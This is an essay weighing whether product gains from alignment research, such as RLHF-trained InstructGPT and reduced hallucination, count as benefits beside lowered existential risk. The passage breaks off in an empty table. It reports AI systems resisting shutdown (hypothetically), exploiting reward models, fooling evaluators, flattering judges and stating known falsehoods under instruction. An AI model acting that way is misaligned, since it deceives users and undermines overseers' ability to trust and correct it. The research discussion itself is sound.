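# Product Improvements from AI Alignment Research: Welfare Benefit or Commercial Value?

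## Why near-term benefits matter when only a few centuries are counted

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Here the term includes work on honesty, so that systems don't state falsehoods, and on robustness, so that they keep behaving as intended on unusual or hostile inputs. The field exists because it is hard to tell a machine exactly what one wants. Developers train an AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting the system towards higher scores, but it can score well for reasons nobody had in mind. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley give the example of a model that learned to play a video game it could win by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was at the right-hand end. When researchers moved it, the model kept heading right. This is harmless in a game, but the worry is that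 a far more capable system with a slightly wrong goal might perform well in training and later resist any attempt to switch it off.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that killed most people would not count if humanity eventually recovered, even thousands of years later. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates much of this literature uses, puts the existential risk over a century at about 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war, although he thinks a full-scale nuclear war has about a 5% chance of happening. Because AI makes up so much of the total risk, people who want to reduce existential risk tend to consider alignment research a high funding priority.

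Some of that research also improves products. In January 2022 OpenAI changed the default models it offered customers. It had trained the old ones, versions of GPT-3, to predict the next word of internet text, which is different from doing what a customer asks. The company retrained them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model towards outputs that people rate more highly. OpenAI had helped to pioneer RLHF in its alignment work, and its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presents the change as the first application of the company's alignment research to its product. The new models followed instructions better and made up facts less often. Raters preferred the outputs of a new model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the old one with 175 billion.

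A technique from safety research gave customers a better writing assistant. A tally of the good done by alignment research could count this improvement alongside the reduction in existential risk, or exclude it as ordinary commercial value that companies would have pursued anyway. Whether the choice matters depends on how much future there is to save, since the benefit of a better writing assistant could be negligible next to preventing human extinction.

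### What a cut in risk is worth

In *High risk, low reward* the philosopher David Thorstad works out the value of reducing existential risk on what he calls the Simple Model. He had used the model before, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), where he credits it to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It makes three assumptions:

1. Every century of human existence has the same value, v.
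2. Every century carries the same existential risk, r.
3. Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows one.

Humanity then survives to enjoy this century's value with probability 1 − r, the next century's with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the series gives the expected value of the future:

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, that comes to 4v. An endless future at that level of risk is worth only four centuries, because humanity probably won't be around for most of it. At a risk of 0.1% per century, the same formula gives 999v. Thorstad uses 20% to represent a pessimistic view, and it is close to what some pessimists believe. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the median participant at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes put the chance of extinction by then at 19%.

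Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century goes up by fr. What survival brings is this century's value plus the expected value of everything afterwards, v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. Multiply the two and r cancels:

fr × v/r = fv

Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut removes more percentage points of risk, but the expected future it protects is shorter. Since f can't exceed 1, no action confined to this century can be worth more than v, however long humanity might last.

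A century of human existence is still a great deal, 800 billion years of life if eight billion people are alive throughout. But many actions that reduce existential risk reduce it by very little. Thorstad's example is an action that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one trillionth. On the Simple Model, this is worth a trillionth of that century, or about ten months of one person's life, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good. Near-term benefits matter again here because they are roughly comparable to the value of the reduction in risk.

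Relaxing the assumptions changes the total less than one might expect. If the Nth century from now is worth N times the present one, the cut is worth fv/r, or 5fv at a risk of 20%. If value grows with the square of N, the cut is worth 45fv at the same risk. When the cut is measured in percentage points, it is worth less if the starting risk is higher. Going from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, while going from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v. Even an action that cut the risk by a tenth in every century would be worth only five-ninths of v if the risk started at 20%.

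### The time of perils

One assumption does change the total drastically. According to the time of perils hypothesis, which people often trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan, existential risk is high now because humanity has acquired dangerous technologies before learning to manage them, and it will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through this period. Let the perilous period last N centuries at risk r, and let the risk afterwards be s per century. The safe future is then worth v(1 − s)/s, by the same formula as before, and a cut of f in this century's risk is worth

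fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is the gain during the perilous period and never exceeds fv. The second is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of safety.

If there is one perilous century with a risk of 20%, and the risk afterwards is 0.01% per century, the safe future is worth 9,999v. The first term is 0.2fv and the second is 0.2f × 9,999v = 1,999.8fv, for a total of 2,000fv. With a single perilous century, the expression reduces to fv × r/s, so the multiplier is the ratio of present risk to later risk. The same action was worth fv on the Simple Model, and only what comes afterwards has changed.

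A co-benefit enjoyed this century doesn't grow in the same way. The table applies Thorstad's formula to a hypothetical research programme that cuts this century's risk by a millionth of its level and leads to better products worth a tenth of a millionth of v. Both numbers are invented, and present risk is 20% throughout.

| How risk develops | Value of the cut in risk | Products, as a share of that value |
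|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20% for ever | fv | 10% |
| Falls to 1% after one century | 20fv | 0.5% |
| Falls to 0.01% after one century | 2,000fv | 0.005% |
| Falls to 0.01% after ten centuries | 269fv | 0.04% |
| Falls to 0.01% after fifty centuries | 1.04fv | 9.7% |

In the first row, the benefits from products could determine which of two rival programmes deserves the money. In the third row, they matter 2,000 times less, so measuring them would be a waste of effort. The last row shows that a safe future doesn't help much if it is too far off. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The person at risk for a weekend should put a lot into surviving until Monday. The person at risk for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and does better to make the remaining days good.

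Thorstad doubts that risk will fall far enough and soon enough, and he considers three reasons to think it will. The first is that humanity will grow wiser. He replies that the changes people have in mind are too small. Uniting all countries, for example, would make the largest of them care about at most twenty times as many people, and the argument needs a change many times greater. The second comes from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who models richer societies as buying more safety until risk dwindles away. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments available, but the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the dangers that worry pessimists most come from technology. The third is that settling other planets would protect humanity. It would help against asteroids, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at only one in ten thousand per century.

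Thorstad leaves AI out of his argument. He mentions in a footnote that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks, but he sets the idea aside as too large for the paper. In a comment on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the argument, Larks objected that this is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. Another commenter, Wei Dai, found a constant high risk hard to picture once technology has matured, since a civilisation could by then defend itself against every known threat and would no longer be surprised by new inventions. A third, titotal, thought it wishful to expect aligned AI to reduce every other risk to almost zero forever, and pointed out that permanently halving a 20% risk would only raise the value of the future from 4v to 9v.

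For most causes the omission would matter little, but for alignment research it is close to the whole dispute, because the event Thorstad sets aside is the one the research is supposed to make go well. His models do show that reducing existential risk has enormous value only if later risk is very low, but they don't show whether successful alignment would make it that low.

A safe future can dominate the sum even for someone who isn't confident it will happen. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that to keep the expected value modest, one has to think there is essentially no chance of getting risk down to essentially zero, which is hard to justify. A rough calculation supports this. Someone who gives the third row of the table a 1% chance and the first row 99% should value the cut at about 21fv. The products then add about half of one percent, which is small but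 a hundred times their share in the third row. People who reject this way of handling small chances of very large gains will give near-term benefits more weight.

### Leaving the far future out

Shulman and Thornley also make a case for reducing catastrophic risk that doesn't depend on any of this. They think governments cannot base policy on the value of future generations, partly because many people don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if those generations never existed, and partly because the premise would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. They instead count only American lives and use the kind of standard cost-benefit analysis that US agencies apply to road safety.

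They focus on global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. These overlap with existential risks but are not the same. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade, with up to $10 billion going to AI safety and governance. They assume the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during that decade by 0.1 percentage points.

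- A catastrophe that kills five billion out of fewer than nine billion people gives each American at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it. Cutting its probability by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $7 million at the bottom of its range, which makes the lives worth $1.27 trillion.
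- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years, as if every life were saved at the very end of the decade, brings this down to $646 billion.

The package passes the cost-benefit test, and about $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. Most of the inputs are conservative. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic than the assumed 0.1. With a 0.5-point reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. The weakest input is the 0.1-point reduction. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That share can't be measured, and the benefit is proportional to it.

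They then list benefits that the calculation leaves out. The measures would also prevent smaller catastrophes and save people in other countries. Deaths from nuclear winter or an engineered plague are arguably worse than deaths on the road, which would justify a higher value per life. Better AI products are not on the list. The chapter mentions consumer goods only once, as something people might have to do without if governments regulated new technology too cautiously.

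More recent work has the same gap. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he considers, even with no weight on future generations. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. In his model, every dollar spent on safety reduces consumption by a dollar, and its only benefit is a lower chance of extinction. If some of this spending also improved the products people use, the improvements would offset part of the lost consumption, and safety would cost less than Jones assumes.

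By Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, so spending $10 billion on AI safety and governance would pay for itself if it lowered that chance by about one in 65,000. Anyone who believes it would do that much can justify the spending without counting product improvements. Someone who suspects that the research does almost nothing for catastrophic risk could still support it for the products alone, if they were worth $10 billion to Americans in present value and would not have existed otherwise, though both conditions are hard to establish.

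### What counts as a co-benefit

The term co-benefit is familiar from climate policy. The *Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines it as a positive effect that a measure with one objective has on another objective, increasing the total benefit to society or the environment. Alfredsson's *Co-Benefits of Climate Policy* separates the co-benefits of policies that aim to cut greenhouse gas emissions from those of policies with other aims. AI has both kinds. Alignment research can improve products, and a company that makes its products more reliable to sell more of them may also reduce some risks.

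Here a co-benefit is a good effect of an intervention other than its main aim. The main aim of alignment research is to reduce existential risk, and the co-benefit that matters most below is product spillover, an improvement in AI products on the market that results from the research. Lives that the research saves by preventing extinction belong to the main aim, so including them as a co-benefit would count them twice. Harmful side effects count as negative co-benefits. For example, OpenAI warned in 2022 that a model trained to follow instructions may be easier to misuse, since some users will give it harmful instructions.

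Calling something a co-benefit can hide three separate questions, and a confident answer to one of them settles neither of the others.

Raters' preferences and customers' payments are evidence that a model's outputs are valuable to users, but they don't measure that value. Users gain the consumer surplus, which is what the product is worth to them minus what they pay, and a company's revenue shows only what they pay. People also sometimes prefer things that are bad for them.

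The counterfactual benefit of research is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a new training method is worth $1 billion a year to users, and product teams would have found it on their own two years later. Then the research gave users $2 billion in benefits, even if they use the method for decades.

In the same example, the $2 billion may not be a reason for a philanthropist to fund the research. If the method makes a product easier to sell, the company may be willing to pay for the research itself. If it would have paid for the same work at the same time, a grant would produce none of the $2 billion and would only save the company some money.

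## Preference-based fine-tuning and the products built on it

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict internet text, gave GPT-3 a lot of knowledge but didn't make it a good assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked the largest GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. It produced three more requests for stories. When they asked what a list in some code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and didn't pick one. They chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior, but they didn't select among the outputs. Both outputs are sensible predictions, because a writing prompt on the internet often appears in a list of writing prompts, and a question about code may well come from a quiz.

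GPT-3 could do better than this if the user put a few requests with good answers at the top of the input, because the model tended to continue the pattern. This is called few-shot prompting. But it takes skill, and few people want an assistant that needs it. The alternative is fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. RLHF is one form of fine-tuning.

### One prompt, from demonstration to reward

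Suppose a customer asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and goes home, which Ouyang and colleagues give as a typical request. The stories and scores below are hypothetical, and the real project used different sets of prompts at different steps.

First, a labeler, a contractor who writes and judges text for the developer, writes the story as a demonstration. The developer then trains GPT-3 to give each word of the story a higher probability when it follows this request. OpenAI did this with about 13,000 prompts. Labelers had to write most of the prompts themselves, because customers of the original GPT-3 rarely sent it plain instructions. After this supervised fine-tuning, the model answers the request with a story, though not always a good one.

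People usually find it easier to judge a story than to write one, so from here on the labelers only compare. The fine-tuned model writes several stories, say four. In story A the bear befriends the seal and goes home, in B it stays at the beach, C rambles, and D stops before the seal appears. A labeler ranks them in that order, which yields six pairs in which the preferred story is known. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

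Nobody can rank everything the model will ever write, so the developer trains a second model to predict the rankings. This reward model takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a single number, r(x, y). For a prompt with K ranked outputs, training minimises

loss = −(1/P) × Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where P = K(K − 1)/2 is the number of pairs, the sum runs over all of them, y_w is the output the labeler preferred and y_l is the other one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the reward model gives story A a score of 1.5 and story B a score of 0.5, it predicts that a labeler will prefer A with probability σ(1), or 73%. The labeler did prefer A, so this pair adds 0.31 to the sum of losses. Had the labeler preferred B, it would have added 1.31, and training would have pushed the two scores towards each other and then past each other.

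In the last step the language model writes new stories, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring outputs more likely. No person reads these stories. The danger is that the reward model is only an approximation, which is most reliable for the kind of text that labelers compared. A language model that trains against it for long enough may find strange outputs that score well and that any labeler would reject. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning:

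total reward = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the output, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model assigned to it, and OpenAI set β to 0.02. Suppose a 200-word bear story has a score of 2. If training has raised the probability of each word by about 10%, the logarithm is about 19, the penalty is 0.38, and the total reward is 1.62. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives an odd text of the same length a score of 3, but the text only becomes likely if the probability of each word rises by 65%. The penalty is then about 2 and the total reward is 1, which is lower than the ordinary story's.

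Developers can repeat the cycle, with new rankings of the improved model's outputs, a new reward model and another round of reinforcement learning.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

RLHF came out of research on how to give a machine a goal that nobody can write down precisely. The idea of inferring goals from choices has older roots in economics, but *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others with popularising the method in its present form. That work trained simple simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. In 2019 and 2020, researchers applied the method to language models that summarise text. The 2022 paper on the InstructGPT models extended it to almost anything a customer might ask for.

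InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's alignment team, and Christiano was a co-author. The InstructGPT paper presents the work as part of a programme to find alignment methods that would still work on much more capable systems, and notes that several proposals for aligning superhuman AI build on RLHF. It also acknowledges that some problems may only appear in superhuman systems, which is a drawback of working on current models. Product teams might have developed something similar, since companies were already fine-tuning models on human data for particular uses, but this project had a different purpose.

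The research also depended on the product. OpenAI released an early InstructGPT, trained only on demonstrations, in beta in early 2021, and most of the prompts for the later training steps came from customers who tried it. The researchers also learned what customers used the model for. About 57% of requests were for generation or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering, which are common tasks in academic test sets.

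RLHF then spread quickly. ChatGPT followed at the end of 2022, and Nathan Lambert's lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* credits RLHF with the direct, conversational answers and concise style that made ChatGPT practical for everyday use. In 2023, Casper and colleagues listed GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat as models that relied on RLHF.

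### How much better InstructGPT was

About 40 labelers produced the training data and did most of the judging. They preferred the outputs of even the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the largest GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (175B). The table gives the main results for larger models or for all sizes combined.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| 175B InstructGPT against 175B GPT-3 | Labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time |
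| Same, with few-shot prompting for GPT-3 | Labelers preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time |
| 175B InstructGPT against the model trained only on demonstrations | Labelers preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time |
| Invented content in closed-domain tasks | 21%, against 41% for GPT-3 |
| Toxic output when the prompt asks for respect | About 25% less than GPT-3 |
| Two tests of social bias | No significant improvement |

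In a closed-domain task, such as summarising an article, the answer should contain only information from the input, so labelers can spot invented content by comparing the two.

The 85% figure somewhat overstates what RLHF did for skilled customers, who would already have used few-shot prompting. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before GPT-3's prompts, and InstructGPT's share fell to 71% when GPT-3 used the best text they found. The 73% figure comes closest to isolating the contribution of preferences, since both models in that comparison had learned from demonstrations and only one had gone through the later steps.

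Ouyang and colleagues checked some obvious ways the test might have been unfair. They used prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. These customers had written their prompts for InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts that people had written for GPT-3. A separate group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original group did. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time, so training on many tasks with instructions wasn't enough to match it.

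The gains in safety were less consistent than the gains in helpfulness. InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3 when it wasn't asked to be respectful, and much more toxic than GPT-3 when it was asked to be toxic, a misuse risk that OpenAI had warned about. InstructGPT also made silly mistakes. It offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and it said there were too many factors to predict the outcome when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much in answers like the second because they had told labelers to reward humility, and the reward model learned to do the same.

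Fine-tuning took far less computation than pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each being the work a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second completes in a day. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining total. These figures exclude the labelers' wages and failed experiments, but even with those included, the project cost only a fraction of what GPT-3 did. The researchers concluded that for their customers, more work on aligning existing models was a better investment than a model 100 times larger.

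### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is the performance, money or time a developer loses by making a system aligned. The first versions of InstructGPT had one, doing worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (picking a plausible continuation) and French-to-English translation. This was probably because reinforcement learning pushed the model towards answers to customers' requests that labelers liked, and the reward included nothing to preserve skills those requests rarely used.

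The researchers' remedy was to keep some pretraining going. During reinforcement learning they also showed the model ordinary text from GPT-3's training data, eight examples for every output it wrote, and rewarded it for predicting that text well. This adds a term to the objective, which becomes

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(text)

The first average is over the model's own outputs and the second is over the ordinary text. The weight γ was 27.8. With this change, performance recovered at least partly on every test and exceeded GPT-3's on HellaSwag, and labelers liked the outputs about as much as before. The model still trailed GPT-3 on translation, DROP and a version of SQuAD. When the researchers instead tried a stronger drift penalty, the reward fell a lot and the scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered.

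A large alignment tax would have mattered for safety as well as sales, because it would have given companies a reason to prefer unaligned models. Alignment made the product better on balance, since customers lost a little accuracy on tasks they seldom needed and got a model whose answers labelers usually preferred. This is the clearest example of product spillover from alignment research, but it concerns one method and customers' requests in 2021 and 2022, and other methods may involve a worse tradeoff.

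### What has become of RLHF by 2026

Developers have since replaced most parts of the original recipe. One of the first to go, in many projects, was the separate reward model. With the drift penalty in place, the model that maximises the average total reward has a known form, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + c(x)

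The unknown c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one story about the bear from that of another. Putting this difference into the pairwise loss gives

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)])

which contains no reward model at all. The developer can train the language model directly on the labelers' comparisons, without having it write anything new. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as a cheaper descendant of RLHF. Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024. In June 2026, in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers observed that it had since disappeared from almost all the leading recipes.

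Another change was to let AI systems do much of the judging. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, had a model compare outputs against a written list of principles, the constitution, and used its verdicts instead of human judgments about harm. Versions of both ideas are now common. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the chip company NVIDIA trained a reward model on human preferences and then steered it with written principles on topics such as safety. The reward model is itself a language model that reasons before it gives a score. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which reward models of this kind generalised better than older ones, with less risk that the model being trained would exploit them. The risk remains, though. While building *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA found that larger models were increasingly good at exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, so it built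 a larger one.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model. For tasks with no simple test of success, DeepSeek's language model scores its own attempts against written criteria, and the company trains it to judge and answer at the same time. This needs only a small set of human annotations.

The biggest change is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems and code, where the developer doesn't need to predict what people will like. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the procedure as very similar to RLHF, except that a simple function can replace the reward model, giving a positive reward for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. Developers often leave out the drift penalty too. Lambert agrees with the usual explanation, that a correct answer is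 the real goal, whereas a reward model only approximates preferences that are themselves an approximation. Requests like the one for a bear story can't be checked this way, so they still need a judge of some kind.

Since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, most published recipes have centred on training with checkable tasks. The Nemotron 3 Super report calls this the primary stage. It puts RLHF last, as a separate stage to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with people, although NVIDIA also used the preference-based judge earlier. *What Broke & Why* notes that developers who train models for reasoning or agentic work often skip preference tuning.

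### How much of it is left

Developers now often end post-training, the training that follows pretraining, by combining several specialist models. They train one copy of the model to write software, another to reason about science, another to chat, and so on. The final model then answers prompts of each kind, and developers adjust it towards the probabilities that the matching specialist, its teacher, would have given each word in the answer. The share of prompts assigned to a teacher trained on preferences roughly indicates how much preference learning remains.

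NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) reports that, for the larger of its two models, the alignment teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second. NVIDIA trained this teacher mainly with RLHF.

- The first round had 30 steps of 512 prompts, or 15,360 in all, of which about 3,070 went to the alignment teacher.
- The second had 40 steps of 1,024 prompts, or 40,960 in all, of which about 12,290 went to it.
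- Together that is 15,360 out of 56,320 prompts, or about 27%.

This probably overestimates its share of the computation, since software and reasoning tasks tend to need longer responses than chat. It also covers only the combining stage. An earlier stage mixed RLHF with checkable tasks, but the report doesn't give the proportions. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, there is only a count of teachers. NVIDIA used RLHF to train one of the eleven for chat, and used some RLHF in training another to follow instructions and stick to facts.

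The best available figure is about a quarter, from one company that publishes its methods. For DeepSeek-V4, it would be lower counting only direct human preferences and higher counting every score from an AI judge. Lambert's impression is that laboratories probably still use some human preference data, that synthetic data plays a much bigger role, and that reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning, though he notes that this reflects only what laboratories have made public. Timbers thinks the decline is partly due to fashion, and he reads the Nemotron 3 Super report as showing large gains from its old-fashioned RLHF stage.

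The estimated benefit of RLHF research depends on how much later work is credited to it. The figure is far larger if it includes all reinforcement learning on language models than if it includes only training on human preferences. Those preferences still shape a chatbot's tone, clarity and helpfulness, but they have less to do with whether an AI agent can fix a bug. Lambert's textbook gives the broader view some support, since it describes RLHF as the precursor of today's reasoning models. But RLHF may only have led to those models sooner than they would have appeared anyway.

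### What a labeler's preference measures

When InstructGPT's labelers weren't sure how to rank two outputs in the final evaluation, their instructions told them to ask themselves which one they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The resulting win rate measures how often people prefer an output, not how much. Labelers might have preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time if every answer had been very slightly clearer, and they might have done the same if every answer had saved the customer an hour. The reward model's scores don't measure absolute value either. Adding 10 to all of them leaves every difference, and therefore the loss, unchanged, so the model can rank story A above story B without indicating whether either was worth having. OpenAI had to choose a zero point, and set it so that the labelers' own demonstrations scored zero on average. Consumer surplus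 is measured in money, and neither the win rate nor the reward scores can be converted into a dollar amount.

The labelers were also not the users, so they had to guess what each person wanted without knowing who had sent the request or why. Most comparisons had a single labeler, and when several people judged the same outputs, they agreed about 73% of the time. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. OpenAI told the labelers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but reversed the order for the final evaluation.

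Even a perfect record of customers' wishes would omit the interests of some people the product affects. For example, a customer of OpenAI might be a company that wants its users to spend as long as possible on its platform, which may not be good for those users. A labeler comparing two persuasive emails also has no way to register the recipients' interests.

Labelers can only reward what they notice. Casper and colleagues describe how researchers tried to train a robotic hand to grasp an object by having people judge flat images of it. The hand learned instead to move between the object and the viewer, which looked the same to the evaluators. Language models can similarly get higher ratings by sounding confident when they are wrong, or by agreeing with the person judging them. More time doesn't necessarily help. In one study that Casper and colleagues cite, people had unlimited time to check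 a model's summaries and still missed more than half of the critical errors.

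## Work on hallucination and what it is worth to users

Errors that labelers miss end up in the product. Many of them are hallucinations, plausible statements that are false or unsupported. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

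When a model is told to give a date only if it knows it, and it guesses, the customer sees a defect, like an invented entry in a reference book. The guess is also a failure of alignment, because the model didn't follow its instructions. It is a more serious failure of honesty when a model has the right information and states something else. People who supervise AI systems rely partly on those systems' reports on their own work, and they can't do that if a capable system's reports depart from what it knows. Anthropic found a mild case in its model Mythos 5.1. When a customer's standing instructions asked for claims the model knew to be false, and the harm seemed low, it complied more often than other recent Claude models.

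Anthropic's alignment assessments cover both hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy), and the company reports that Sonnet 5 improved markedly on both compared with Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists reducing hallucinations among that model's core training objectives. Because the same training serves both safety and sales, it is hard to tell which one motivated a given project.

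### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues start with pretraining and assume, generously, that every statement in the training text is true. Let V be the set of valid statements a model might plausibly produce, and E the set of plausible errors. Any language model can double as a judge of which is which, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Now test this judge on a mixture, half of it true statements from the training text and half errors picked at random. If the judge gets a share m of them wrong, then

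model's own error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements the judge accepts and the frequency of those statements in the training text.

To see where the 2 comes from, suppose the judge accepts a tenth of the errors and rejects a tenth of the true statements, so that m is also a tenth. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model will produce one of them more than 10% of the time. The rejected true statements make up 10% of the training text, so a calibrated model must give about 10% of its probability to statements below the threshold. The true statements among these have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, which is close to zero when errors far outnumber truths, so nearly all of this second 10% goes to errors too. The model's error rate is then about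 20%, or 2m.

For any person's birthday, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If the birthday never came up in training, no judge can tell the true date from the others, so m, the judge's error rate, is close to a half, and a model that gives a date will nearly always be wrong. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing indicates how common such gaps are. It puts the chance that the next item is new at roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will seldom get Einstein's wrong, because that date appears many times.

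The argument requires δ to be small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model's probabilities are all off by some factor, rescaling them would improve its predictions of the training text, so training pushes the model towards doing so. Hallucinations therefore come from pretraining that works as intended, and cleaner text wouldn't remove them.

Other errors arise because language models receive text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters awkward. When the researchers asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek's R1, which reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

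Mohsin, Umer and colleagues argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. They imagine a list of all possible models and construct a set of true answers that differs from each model's answers on at least one question. In response to earlier arguments of this kind, Kalai and colleagues argue that a program would never hallucinate if it had a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the response "I don't know" for everything else. The two results are compatible because the proof counts "I don't know" as a failure, though users have good reason to treat it differently from a false answer.

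Kalai and colleagues argue that developers don't train the guessing away afterwards because popular benchmarks reward it. Of the ten benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that guesses when it is unsure will beat an otherwise identical model that admits it, since a guess is sometimes right. Developers compete on these scores, so a separate test of hallucination doesn't help much if every other test rewards guessing.

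### A score that pays for admitting ignorance

Their remedy is to change the marking. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The average score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than t, the stated confidence threshold. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper mistakenly gives 2), and 9 points at t = 0.9. A model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering at t = 0.5 and loses 0.6 at t = 0.75. Ordinary marking sets t = 0, so any guess is worth making.

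Some school exams already penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that each question should also state how confident a model must be to answer, because developers will otherwise disagree about how cautious a model should be. They say well-known benchmarks should include these thresholds. A model that adjusts to the stated threshold can then be best at every threshold.

The same arithmetic applies to users. Suppose a right answer gains a user 10 points, a false one loses them 30 because they act on it, and an abstention changes nothing. Two hypothetical models each get 100 questions.

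| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
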